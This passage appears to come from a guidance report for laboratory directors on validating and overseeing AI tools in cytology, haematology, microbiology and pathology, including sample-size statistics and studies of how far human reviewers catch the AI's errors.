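*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), a study of 0.7 million women, supports having cytologists read fewer slides. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI classed as normal. But they could still have disagreed with the AI on as many as 1,000 of every 100,000 women it classed as normal. A cytologist's agreement is also weaker evidence than a biopsy, since the cytologist may miss the same abnormal cells as the AI.

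A smaller randomised trial in *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* (2024) compared AI alone, cytopathologists alone and the two together. Adding the cytopathologist to the AI made little difference to sensitivity but reduced false alarms. If this holds elsewhere, reviewers would be most useful on slides the AI flags as abnormal, which favours the second or third arrangement. MAVARIC is a reason for caution, though, because people reading slides in full in that trial caught disease that assisted readers missed.

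### Blood cells and culture plates

Image analysers such as CellaVision's find white blood cells on a stained smear, photograph them and suggest a type for each. An operator confirms or changes the suggestions. The cells appear side by side on a screen, so a misclassified cell is fairly easy to spot, and checking a hundred takes little time.

Even so, the operator sees only the cells that the analyser photographed. If 1% of a patient's white cells are blasts, a random sample of 100 cells will contain no blasts 37% of the time, and a sample of 200 will contain none 13% of the time. A technologist counting 100 cells under a microscope has the same problem. Checking the photographs more carefully wouldn't solve it, and written rules that require a wider search of the smear when a blood count is suspicious would help more.

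Most culture plates are negative, which is the argument for letting APAS Independence screen out plates without growth. With PhenoMATRIX, a microbiologist must still view every image. A missed urine infection will also often be discovered later, because the patient still has symptoms and the doctor sends another specimen. Missed blasts, however, can delay the diagnosis of acute leukaemia, which may kill within weeks.

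It therefore makes sense for an operator to confirm the blood cells and for software to clear many of the plates, even if both algorithms are equally accurate.

### Biopsies that the AI calls negative

Releasing negative biopsies without review would save pathologists a lot of time. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how this might work. The researchers ran an Ibex algorithm on 848 consecutive stomach biopsy cases from three health boards in Wales. Pathologists had already reported every case without the AI, and the researchers simulated how the algorithm's alerts would have reordered the queue.

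The AI flagged all 40 cases in the malignant group, which included high-grade precancers. Six of these had been waiting in the routine queue, where reports typically take 15 to 30 working days. The AI also detected eight lesions that pathologists had missed, including a cancer that one had reported as a benign ulcer.

The AI flagged about 185 cases, including false alarms. Releasing the rest unread would have spared pathologists from reading about 660 cases, nearly four in five. But the study can't show that this would be safe. With only 40 malignant cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 91.2% to 100%. To be reasonably sure that the AI misses fewer than 1% of cancers, researchers would need to test it on about 300 cancers with no misses, which would take roughly 6,400 cases at the same prevalence.

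The study also did not check cases further when the AI and the pathologist agreed, so it counted any cancer that both missed as a correct negative. Anyone proposing to release biopsies unread would need to follow up a sample of these patients or have a second pathologist read their slides independently. Several authors work for Ibex, which is another reason to want an independent study.

A stomach biopsy without cancer may still show inflammation or *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers and raises the risk of cancer. The AI highlighted some of these findings, but the study didn't measure how reliably it did so. If the laboratory reported the biopsy as "negative", a patient with *H. pylori* might not get antibiotics.

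AI can also miss cancers that a pathologist would find obvious. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (2025), the algorithm missed three slides with high-grade cancer, two of them in the highest of five grades. Both study pathologists confirmed the cancers, and according to the paper, a pathologist would be highly unlikely to have missed them. Patients usually have several slides, so the AI might have flagged another slide from the same patient. Still, a low overall miss rate doesn't mean that the missed cancers will be small or borderline.

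*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, finds consistent benefits when AI assists a pathologist, mostly in retrospective studies. That evidence doesn't apply to biopsies that no pathologist reads, because the pathologists in those studies were there to catch the AI's errors.

### A procedure for deciding

The director should first check whether the law or the product's instructions already require a person. If they don't, four questions remain:

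1. How much harm could a missed error do?
2. Could treatment reverse the harm once someone noticed?
3. Would a later test reveal the error in time?
4. How strong is the evidence that the system rarely misses one?

The director should use the first three answers to decide how much evidence to demand. If a miss could cause serious, permanent harm and no later test is likely to reveal it, a person should see every result until a large study with independent follow-up shows that this review is unnecessary. If the harm is reversible or would soon become apparent, reviewing flagged results and a random sample is usually enough, and the laboratory can shrink the sample as it gathers evidence. If the system applies written rules that staff have tested thoroughly, a person may need to see only the results that the rules hold for review.

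| | Potassium within all limits | Urine culture the software calls negative | Stomach biopsy with no AI alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a miss | Dangerous heart rhythm, in a few patients | Untreated infection | Untreated cancer |
| Reversible? | Usually, if noticed quickly | Usually | Often not, after months of delay |
| Would a later test reveal it? | Often within a day on a ward; perhaps not for months in an outpatient | Often, if symptoms persist | Only if the patient has another endoscopy |
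| Evidence | Strong, because staff can test each rule at its limits | Varies with the instrument and local plates | All 40 malignant cases flagged in one study |
| Who looks | A person sees held results only | A person sees flagged plates and a random sample of negatives | A pathologist sees every case |

Whether a person must see a result can depend on the patient as well as the test. Doctors often screen pregnant women for urine infections that cause no symptoms, so a missed infection may not prompt a second specimen. A laboratory could send all plates from pregnant women to a microbiologist and let the software clear those from other patients. Staff would have to check about 3,000 cleared plates and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrongly cleared.

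A laboratory that handles 10,000 stomach biopsy cases a year, with the same prevalence as in Wales, would see about 470 malignant ones. If the AI's true sensitivity were at the bottom of the confidence interval, the laboratory would report about 40 of those as negative. The Welsh pathologists missed one in 40, which would be about 12 here. The AI may be better than that, but a sample of 40 cancers is too small to tell. For now, the laboratory can use the AI to move suspicious cases to the front of the queue while pathologists continue to read the rest.

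## Validating the algorithm before it is used on patients

Who must review a result depends on how often the software is wrong. A laboratory can't rely on the vendor's brochure for that error rate, so it has to run the algorithm on its own specimens from cases where it already knows the answer.

Albert (2025) describes in CAP Today how the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) in Galveston tested Ibex's prostate algorithm, which it wanted to use for a second look at slides after its pathologists' review. The department's acting chair and his colleagues picked 318 slides from the archive, 104 malignant and 214 benign, and the chair reviewed every one to confirm the diagnosis. The software rated each slide's probability of cancer as high, medium or low. It rated 91% of the malignant slides high and the rest medium, and two benign slides high. The department reported a sensitivity of 100%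 and a specificity of 99%.

Those are good results, but the two figures use different thresholds. A medium rating counts as a detection in the sensitivity figure, but only a high rating counts as a false alarm in the specificity figure. If only "high" counts as positive, sensitivity is 91%. If "medium" counts too, specificity depends on how many benign slides the software rated medium, which the article doesn't report. Defining a positive result in a written protocol before running the software prevents this problem.

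### Cleared products, and algorithms a laboratory builds or modifies

As explained earlier, CLIA requires a laboratory to verify the maker's figures for an unmodified FDA-authorised product, and to establish its own for anything it builds or modifies. The regulation uses the vocabulary of blood chemistry. For software that looks for cancer on slides, it translates roughly like this:

| | Authorised product, used as directed | Own or modified algorithm |
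|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Show that local results match the maker's | Establish sensitivity and specificity for the intended use |
| Precision | Show that repeat scans agree as well as the maker states | Measure variation between days, staining batches and scanners |
| Detection limit | Use the maker's figure | Find the smallest area of cancer the software reliably detects |
| Interference | Follow the maker's stated limits | Test folded tissue, blur, pen marks and thick sections |
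| Threshold | Check that it suits local patients | Set it on one group of cases and test it on another |

Albert writes that laboratories need to fully validate even a tool with FDA authorisation. This goes further than the regulation, but it is sensible while there is so little guidance. Nicholas Spies, a member of CAP's AI Committee, told her that an ordinary test validation may not be enough for AI, particularly for unusual cases and biases.

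A laboratory can modify a product without changing its code. In 2021 the FDA limited Paige Prostate, another cancer detector, to images from one Philips scanner. A laboratory that uses such a product with images from a different scanner is running a modified test and is responsible for the work in the right-hand column.

There is no official procedure for this validation yet. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) noted that pathology laboratories had no formal guidelines for this work. It proposed 15 recommendations, including sample-size calculations, precision studies and proper documentation, according to CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts*. CAP has been writing a fuller guide to implementing AI, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026. CLSI's guideline EP49, on clinical performance studies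 of tests in general, is also useful. It emphasises choosing a suitable comparator and matching the study's design to the test's intended use.

### Start with the intended use and the person's role

The protocol should begin by stating what the software does, which specimens it is used on, and what a person does with the output. This statement should be specific enough to test, such as *second look at prostate needle biopsies, after a pathologist has read every slide* rather than *AI support for prostate pathology*.

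The person's role determines which errors matter most. If a pathologist reads every slide as carefully as before, a cancer the software misses leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, so the main problem is false alarms. If nobody reads the slides the software marks negative, each missed cancer leads to a wrong report. The same algorithm could therefore reasonably pass validation for the first use and fail it for the second.

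UTMB's chair describes the tool as solely a second look. One of his pathologists also uses its ratings each morning to decide which slides need extra stains that day, and she reads the others later. This is a sensible way to save time, but it is a separate use that typically fails by delaying a diagnosis, so a protocol should cover both uses. The department has been more careful with the software's tumour grading, leaving it switched off until it can run its own study. In a letter to the FDA, ADLM similarly wants laboratories to restrict the use of algorithms beyond what they have validated.

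### Choosing the cases

The validation cases should resemble those the software will be used on. The slides should be prepared with current stains, scanned on the scanner the laboratory will use, and taken from local patients, including those whose earlier treatment has changed their tissue. Slides from ten years ago may be easy to find but were probably stained differently.

Consecutive cases give the fairest test, but few of them are cancers. In the Welsh study of stomach biopsies, 40 of 848 consecutive cases were malignant. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 4,240 cases to collect 200 malignant ones. Most laboratories therefore add known positives from the archive, as UTMB did. Its set included high- and low-grade cancers, slivers of tumour, unusual variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer.

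Archive cases can make the software look better than it is. The first hundred hits in a search for "adenocarcinoma" will be mostly obvious tumours, and sensitivity on those is a poor guide to sensitivity on small ones. An enriched set also can't show how often an alarm will be right in daily use, as the Pap figures earlier showed. One solution is to use the enriched set to measure sensitivity and a few hundred consecutive cases to measure how many false alarms the pathologists will have to deal with.

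### Deciding what the right answer is

The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends that at least three pathologists set the reference standard for findings a pathologist can see. Pathologists disagree about borderline cases, and three can settle them by majority vote. The statement accepts a single pathologist when a laboratory is adding a local check to a manufacturer's validation, because few laboratories can spare more. UTMB's approach fits this exception.

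For something nobody can see on the slide, such as a mutation, the standard has to be the DNA result.

The experts should read independently and without seeing the AI's output. Re-examining only the cases where the software and the original report disagree would save time, but it would have the same weakness as the Welsh study, which could not detect cancers that both had missed.

Disputed cases should also stay in the test set. Suppose a panel agrees at once on 180 of 200 cancers and argues about the other 20 before confirming them. The software finds 176 of the 180 and 12 of the 20. Dropping the disputed cases gives a sensitivity of 97.8%, and keeping them gives 94%. The second figure applies to real work, which includes the hard slides.

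### Acceptance limits and sample size

The laboratory should write down what counts as passing before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who have spent a year buying the system will be inclined to accept almost any figure. Sensitivity and specificity are the obvious measures. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds two more: the burden of false alerts and, for software that reports probabilities, the accuracy of those probabilities.

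A limit should apply to the confidence interval as well as the headline figure. If the software detects 194 of 200 positive cases, sensitivity is 97%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which works well for percentages near 100) runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. The same 97% means different things at different sizes:

| Positives detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
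| 194 of 200 | 97% | 93.6% to 98.6% |
| 485 of 500 | 97% | 95.1% to 98.2% |

A laboratory that wants to be confident of at least 95% sensitivity would have to reject the first two results and could only just accept the third.

A perfect score needs the same treatment. If the software's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* positive cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. This is 4.9% for 60 cases and 2.8% for UTMB's 104 cancers, none of which were missed. Dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the same result, and the earlier figure of 300 cancers came from this shortcut.

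Software that misses three cancers in every 100 would still have about a 16% chance of detecting every cancer in a test of 60. If six hospitals each ran that test, at least one would probably report perfect sensitivity.

These calculations assume that each case is independent, but 12 slides from one man's prostate aren't, because they share a tumour, a staining batch and often a scanning session. Basing the calculations on the number of patients rather than slides is therefore safer.

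### Running the comparison and looking at the failures

The laboratory should test the exact software version it will use, with routine slides scanned on its routine scanner. To test precision, it should also rescan some slides on different days, because focus and colour may vary between scans and rerunning a stored image would miss this variation. A result that changes from "medium" to "low" when the same slide is rescanned is a problem even if average accuracy is acceptable.

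The software will give no result for some slides. Suppose it detects 184 of 200 cancers, misses six and rejects ten as unreadable. Its sensitivity is 96.8% if the rejected slides are left out and 92% if they are counted as misses. If a pathologist always reads rejected slides, it may be fair to leave them out of the sensitivity figure, but the laboratory should report the ten separately and include them in its workload estimate.

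The laboratory next checks the software's results in subgroups, such as small tumours, rare types, patients who have had radiotherapy, and specimens from each hospital, though many of these groups will contain very few cases. If the software finds all ten cancers of one rare type, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 26%. A laboratory that can't collect more cases should list the type as untested and exclude it from any automatic release.

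Somebody should also look at every miss. Six misses scattered over faint, tiny tumours suggest a limit of the software, while six from a single staining day suggest a laboratory problem, which the laboratory can fix before repeating the test. The repeat needs new cases because the old ones have influenced the setup.

### The director's approval

The laboratory director's approval should cover a specific combination of software version, scanner, stain, specimen type and threshold, along with the person's role. The file should contain the protocol, the case list, all exclusions with reasons, and the failures. The director might approve the software for only some uses, such as for needle biopsies but not for tissue from prostate surgery, or for flagging but not for grading.

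CAP's 2025 accreditation checklist adds a requirement, GEN.20315, for laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks prospectively (Newitt, 2026, *2025 checklist*). CAP intends them to start developing this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. For an algorithm, laboratories might assess what happens if the software goes down or its flag reaches the wrong patient's file.

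### Why validating the slide viewer isn't enough

Many pathology laboratories have already validated their digital slides, but this doesn't validate the algorithm. CAP's guideline for digital slides, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022), recommends at least 60 cases for each use, such as routine stained tissue or frozen sections, and 20 more for extras like special stains if the 60 don't include them. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The gap makes the pathologist less likely to remember a case, but in one experiment pathologists still recognised 40% of cases after two weeks and 31% after four.

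If a pathologist's two readings agree in less than 95% of cases, the laboratory should investigate. Evans and colleagues stress that 95% is not a pass mark. It comes from the average agreement in 33 published studies, 95.2%, so a lower figure means only that agreement was below average. With 60 cases the estimate is also imprecise, since 57 agreements out of 60 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 86% to 98%.

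The guideline excludes automated image analysis, and its method wouldn't suit an algorithm. It measures whether a pathologist reaches the same diagnosis on glass and on screen, not whether the diagnosis is right. A pathologist who misses the same tiny cancer both times counts as concordant. Evans and colleagues chose 60 cases because larger studies found much the same average agreement, but that finding doesn't help determine how many cancers are needed to measure a low miss rate.

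People also adjust for differences in colour and sharpness that can cause software errors. A pathologist may barely notice that one scanner produces pinker images than another. Validating the system for human viewing is therefore a necessary first step, but the algorithm needs its own study on images from the validated scanner.

### Losing accuracy on new scanners and at new sites

Silberman and colleagues cite two studies that quantify this. Aubreville and colleagues trained an algorithm to find dividing cells and ran it on the same slides scanned by three machines. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells it found with the share of its detections that were correct, differed by 20% to 40% between scanners. The tissue and stain were identical, so only the scanning could explain the difference.

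Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues tested a cancer detector across several centres and scanners, which is closer to what happens when a hospital buys a product developed elsewhere. Accuracy varied by 5% to 15% depending on the scanner. If a detector is 95% accurate where its makers built it, losing ten percentage points would triple its error rate, from one case in 20 to three in 20. Hospitals may not notice such a drop in accuracy. The statement's lead author said in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026) that many organisations are deploying these technologies without consistent guidance on validation.

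A laboratory with poor results can test whether its scanner is the cause by arranging to rescan the same slides on the model of scanner that the developer used. If the algorithm then performs well, the scanner is the likely cause. If it still performs poorly, the cause is more likely to be the stain or the patient population.

Silberman and colleagues don't expect a laboratory that replaces a scanner to repeat the whole validation. The laboratory can scan the same slides on both machines and compare the algorithm's outputs, treating the validated scanner as the standard. They suggest 95% agreement as one possible target, but say riskier tasks need a higher one.

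High overall agreement can hide a loss of sensitivity, though. Suppose 100 of 300 slides are malignant and the two scanners disagree on 15. Agreement is 95%, but if all 15 are cancers that the software detects on the old scanner and misses on the new one, sensitivity has fallen by 15 percentage points. A laboratory should therefore set a separate agreement target for malignant slides.

### Reused cases and missing vendor data

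An algorithm will do well on cases it was trained on, so a laboratory building its own detector has to separate training and test cases by patient. If ten slides from one biopsy go into training and two into the test, the network is being tested on a tumour it was trained on.

Repeated testing causes a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its detector on the same 100 cancers, and each version has a true sensitivity of 95%. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 92% chance that at least one version will score 98% or better by luck, and the team will naturally pick that one. The team therefore needs to test the final version on cases that nobody has used to make any choice about the detector.

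Only the vendor knows which cases were used to train a commercial product, so a teaching hospital that once shared slides with the developer could unknowingly test the product on those same slides. The hospital can avoid this by using only cases from after the developer froze the model, provided the vendor will disclose the date. The College of American Pathologists lists overfitting, in which a model does exceptionally well on its training data but fails on new cases, among the challenges of implementing AI. ADLM says laboratories lack the tools and data to check algorithms that run on someone else's servers.

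Before signing the contract, the laboratory should ask the vendor which scanners, hospitals and patient groups the training data came from. If the vendor won't say, the laboratory has to assume that its own scanners and patients may be missing from the data and test more cases, in which case buying a different product may be cheaper.

### Reports drafted by a language model

A flag on a slide is either right or wrong, but a drafted comment may contain a dozen statements, so the laboratory first has to decide what to count. In the comparison of three language models on 25 reports described earlier, GPT-4 scored 93.2%. This can't be the share of reports that were right, because 23 out of 25 is 92% and 24 is 96%, so the score must average something smaller than a whole report. If 99% of statements are correct and each comment contains 12, only about 89% of comments will be free of errors, assuming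 the errors fall at random. Because the doctor receives whole comments, the laboratory should report the percentage of comments without errors as well as the percentage of correct statements.

The protocol should list the kinds of error in advance and grade them by possible harm. The list would include wrong numbers or units, statements with no basis in the data, wrong interpretations, and more certainty than the results justify. Without grades, a misspelt drug name would count the same as an invented diagnosis.

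Omissions need their own method because checking each sentence of a draft doesn't reveal what is missing. For example, suppose a hypothetical patient has a haemoglobin of 79 g/L, low ferritin and a potassium of 6.4 mmol/L. A draft that explains the iron deficiency well but leaves out the potassium contains no false statement, but it omits the most urgent finding. To catch such omissions, specialists should review the results and list what a good comment must mention before they see any draft. They should then score each draft against the list and fail any comment that omits a critical finding. People leave things out too, so scoring some human-written comments in the same way, without telling the scorers which are which, gives the laboratory a fair comparison.

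Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same results can produce a good draft in one run and a poor one in the next. If the model leaves out the potassium in one draft out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. Running 100 reports ten times each produces 1,000 drafts, but they cover only 100 patients, so the laboratory can't treat them as 1,000 independent cases. The share of reports with at least one serious failure in ten runs is more useful than the average over all the drafts.

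The Italian study found no invented statements in 100 reports, but by the same sample-size arithmetic, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The later urinalysis study did find invented statements. A laboratory that has validated a model's draft comments on blood counts should therefore validate it again on a new set of cases before using it for urinalysis.

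## How well people catch the AI's mistakes

A validated algorithm will still be wrong about some patients, and the laboratory relies on a cytologist, technologist or pathologist to catch the errors. Few experiments have tested whether they do. In most of these experiments, AI raised participants' average accuracy, but participants also accepted many of its errors, including some they would have avoided on their own.

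### How wrong advice gets through

A pathologist makes a commission error by calling a benign gland malignant because the software marked it, and an omission error by overlooking a small cancer because the software marked nothing. The radiologist in Medical Protection's hypothetical case makes an omission error.

People can easily miss the AI's mistakes. Looking where it has marked a slide and agreeing with it takes less effort than a full search, and people learn to defer to software that is usually right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises research that links more automation bias to outputs that are more complex to verify. A pathologist can confirm a marked tumour in seconds, but checking a claim that 32% of the cells are tumour cells would mean counting them.

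To measure commission errors, researchers show people wrong advice and count how many follow it. That count overstates the advice's effect, because some of those people would have been wrong anyway. Researchers therefore often record each person's unaided answer first and count only negative consultations, in which the person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. To measure omission errors, they can compare how often people find an abnormality that the software missed with how often they find it unaided.

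Many laboratory results are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards a suggested number. This pull is called anchoring. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the true share of tumour cells in a sample is 35%. A pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 10%, and settles on 22%. The weight of advice is (22 − 40) ÷ (10 − 40), or 0.6, which means the pathologist moved 60% of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. If the laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for a DNA test, this is also a negative consultation, because the pathologist's first estimate correctly made the sample suitable and the final one wrongly makes it unsuitable.

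### Twenty-eight experts estimate tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with this task in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They recruited 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician from a professional network, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Working online, each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel cancer. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half the images.

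The AI was a real cell detector that the researchers trained on one of their three image collections. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others, as a commercial product might on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, which the paper reports as a 7% rate of automation bias.

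In another 29 assessments, the AI's estimate moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct one. So when experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, even though their average error fell. A laboratory using the estimate to decide whether a sample is fit for DNA testing would care more about which side of the threshold it falls on than about the average error.

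There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the difference in severity could easily be chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 21 points. There is better evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried, since the average weight they gave it showed a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

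Those weights come from a modified formula that ignores direction, so someone who moves away from the AI's answer gets a small positive score instead of the negative one they would get on the usual measure. The researchers also fitted a statistical model, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. Research they cite found that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice.

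The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. They had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but bad advice still influenced their estimates.

More experienced people relied on the AI less. People who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

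### What the 7% is a percentage of

The 7% is the share of all 560 AI-assisted assessments that were negative consultations, not the share of AI errors that experts accepted. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right and ones where the expert had been wrong from the start, neither of which could have produced a negative consultation.

The 38 negative consultations, in which wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer, were 7% of all 560 assessments. The paper doesn't report how many assessments could have ended that way. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, the 28 experts would have made 140 assessments with wrong advice, and 38 is 27% of those. Leaving out the assessments where the expert was already wrong would raise the figure further. The true figure depends on how often this AI was wrong, but it is probably well above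 7%.

The design may also have inflated the count of automation bias. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and nobody did the second round without AI. A person who estimated 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later even without AI, but if the AI's estimate also happened to be below 25%, the change would count as automation bias. Some of the improvement in the second round could also have come from practice rather than from the AI.

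The setting may also have affected the results. Participants had no clinical history or other slides from the patient, and they may have been less careful than at work because nobody's treatment depended on their answers. The ASTRAL study found poor agreement between pathologists, which suggested that tumour percentage is hard to judge by eye, so relying on a cell counter is fairly sensible. The result may not apply to finding a cancer that a pathologist can see once someone points to it.

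### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Negative consultations don't include cases where the reviewer starts with the same wrong answer as the AI. These cases are worse for human verification because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to reconsider.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this in what appears to be the same experiment. The number of participants, their ages and experience, and the task all match, so the paper is better read as a second analysis than as independent support for the first.

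In some cases, an expert's first estimate was wrong and the AI's was close to it and wrong in the same direction. The researchers compared these with cases in which the AI's estimate was further from the expert's. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. They were also more confident in the first group, at 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2. The researchers call this confirmation bias. The difference in weights is uncertain, because the first group had only 78 assessments and it is hard to tell whose estimate an expert is following when the two are close. The higher confidence is more worrying in practice, since a confident pathologist is less likely to order another stain or ask a colleague.

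In the lung cancer study *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction 93 times and was correct 26 times.

The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis was also wrong in 93 of them. This is weaker evidence of automation bias than the total suggests, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 were correct diagnoses that became wrong with AI. The AI's errors were evidently concentrated in cases that people also find difficult. The exact percentages don't mean much, because if all eight pathologists read every case, the 120 readings would come from just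 15 cases.

A reviewer catches errors best when their own mistakes are unrelated to those of the person or software they are checking. If the reviewer and the software both struggle with the same unusual tumour, the review will mainly catch errors on easier cases, such as errors caused by a blurred scan.

### The study behind Paige Prostate

The experiment that led the FDA to authorise Paige Prostate in 2021 is larger and closer to practice. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* page, describes 16 pathologists who each read 527 biopsy slides, 171 of them with cancer. They first recorded a diagnosis without help. The software then labelled the slide suspicious or not suspicious and marked the most suspicious spot, if there was one, after which the pathologists could answer again. They could also defer, meaning they would ask for more stains or a second opinion.

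Pathologists' sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8% after they saw the software's output, counting a deferral as a detection. On average, each pathologist initially called 18 of the 171 cancer slides benign and changed about 13 of those after seeing the output. Most of these changes were only to "defer", so the software mainly made them hesitate and seek more information. Each pathologist also changed an average of about 0.75 cancer slides from a detection to benign. The gain in sensitivity ranged from 0.6 percentage points for one specialist in urological pathology to 24 for a general pathologist who had initially missed more than a quarter of the cancers.

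The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially lower. Pathologists usually examine 12 to 14 samples from each man, so a cancer missed in one often turns up in another. They can also order extra stains, which the study didn't allow.

*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment with all 610 slides, including the repeat slides from the same patients that the FDA excluded. The company paid for the study and employed most of its authors. Unlike the FDA summary, the paper examines whether the software was right when a pathologist changed an answer.

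The 16 pathologists made 9,760 pairs of readings. In 341 pairs, a wrong answer became correct or deferred, and in 54, a correct or deferred answer became wrong. The software was right in all 341 of the improved pairs, though this is a little less impressive given that it was right on about 96% of the slides overall.

The paper's accounts of those 54 cases are inconsistent. The text classes 85.2% of them, or 46, as "Paige driven", which it defines as a change that matched a *correct* output, but an answer that matches a correct output can't be wrong. A figure caption attributes losses of only 0.08% of readings, or about eight, to the software. The paper's other counts show that the software was wrong in at least 12 of the 54 cases, so it can't have been right in 46. The 46 must therefore be the cases in which a pathologist followed a wrong output, and the caption has the two groups reversed.

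On its own, the software misclassified 27 slides, of which five were cancerous or suspicious and 22 were benign. Sixteen pathologists read each slide, so they saw a wrong output in 432 readings. The 46 harmful changes are about 11% of those readings.

| Experiment | Acceptable answers that became wrong after wrong advice | Share of all assisted readings | Share of readings with wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
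| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 7% | Not reported |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 12 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Raciti and colleagues | 46 | 0.5% | 11% |

The third column makes automation bias look negligible in the last two experiments, mostly because the AI was seldom wrong. The last column is closer to what a laboratory needs to know, but it still understates the problem because it includes readings in which the pathologist was already wrong and had no correct diagnosis to abandon. In the lung study, at most 39 of the 120 readings could have started out correct, so wrong advice overturned at least 31% of the initially correct diagnoses.

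The Paige Prostate experiment provides little evidence about omission errors. The software missed only five cancerous or suspicious slides, four of them borderline, and the pathologists made a diagnosis before they saw its output. The experiment therefore can't show how thoroughly they would search a slide if "not suspicious" were on the screen from the start. MAVARIC, described earlier, provides better evidence about omission errors because a machine chose what its screeners looked at.

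### Other experiments in pathology

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues measured the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice separately in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020). Eleven pathologists distinguished two types of liver cancer with and without an AI assistant. Their average accuracy barely changed with the assistant, but their odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled when it was right and fell by about three quarters when it was wrong. A pathologist who is right 85% of the time alone would therefore be right about 96% of the time with correct advice and 59% of the time with incorrect advice.

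In an experiment on dividing cells, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, experts reviewed computer-generated labels that included deliberate mistakes. They failed to reject a significant number of these mistakes.

Most reader studies report only the overall effect of AI assistance. According to *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, most research on AI-assisted pathologists hasn't examined whether they still judge independently when the AI's prediction is wrong. For example, *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that AI made pathologists more accurate, about 17% faster, more confident and more likely to agree. However, pathologists who all follow the same program will also agree when it is wrong, and they may feel just as confident.

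### People miss more when errors are rare

These experiments contain far more errors than a reviewer would meet at work, and that probably makes reviewers look better than they are.

Evans, Tambouret and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in screening for cervical cancer*, asked cytologists in Boston and South Wales to decide, without any AI, which photographs of cells showed an abnormality. In one condition half the photographs did, and in the other only 2% or 5% did. Both groups missed a substantially larger share of the abnormalities when they were rare. The Boston group missed 17% when abnormalities were common and 30% when they were rare, and the South Wales group missed 27% and 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so their rates shouldn't be compared with each other.

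When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more real targets. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and cytologists showed it despite their training. Earlier experiments with non-experts suggest that boredom isn't the cause.

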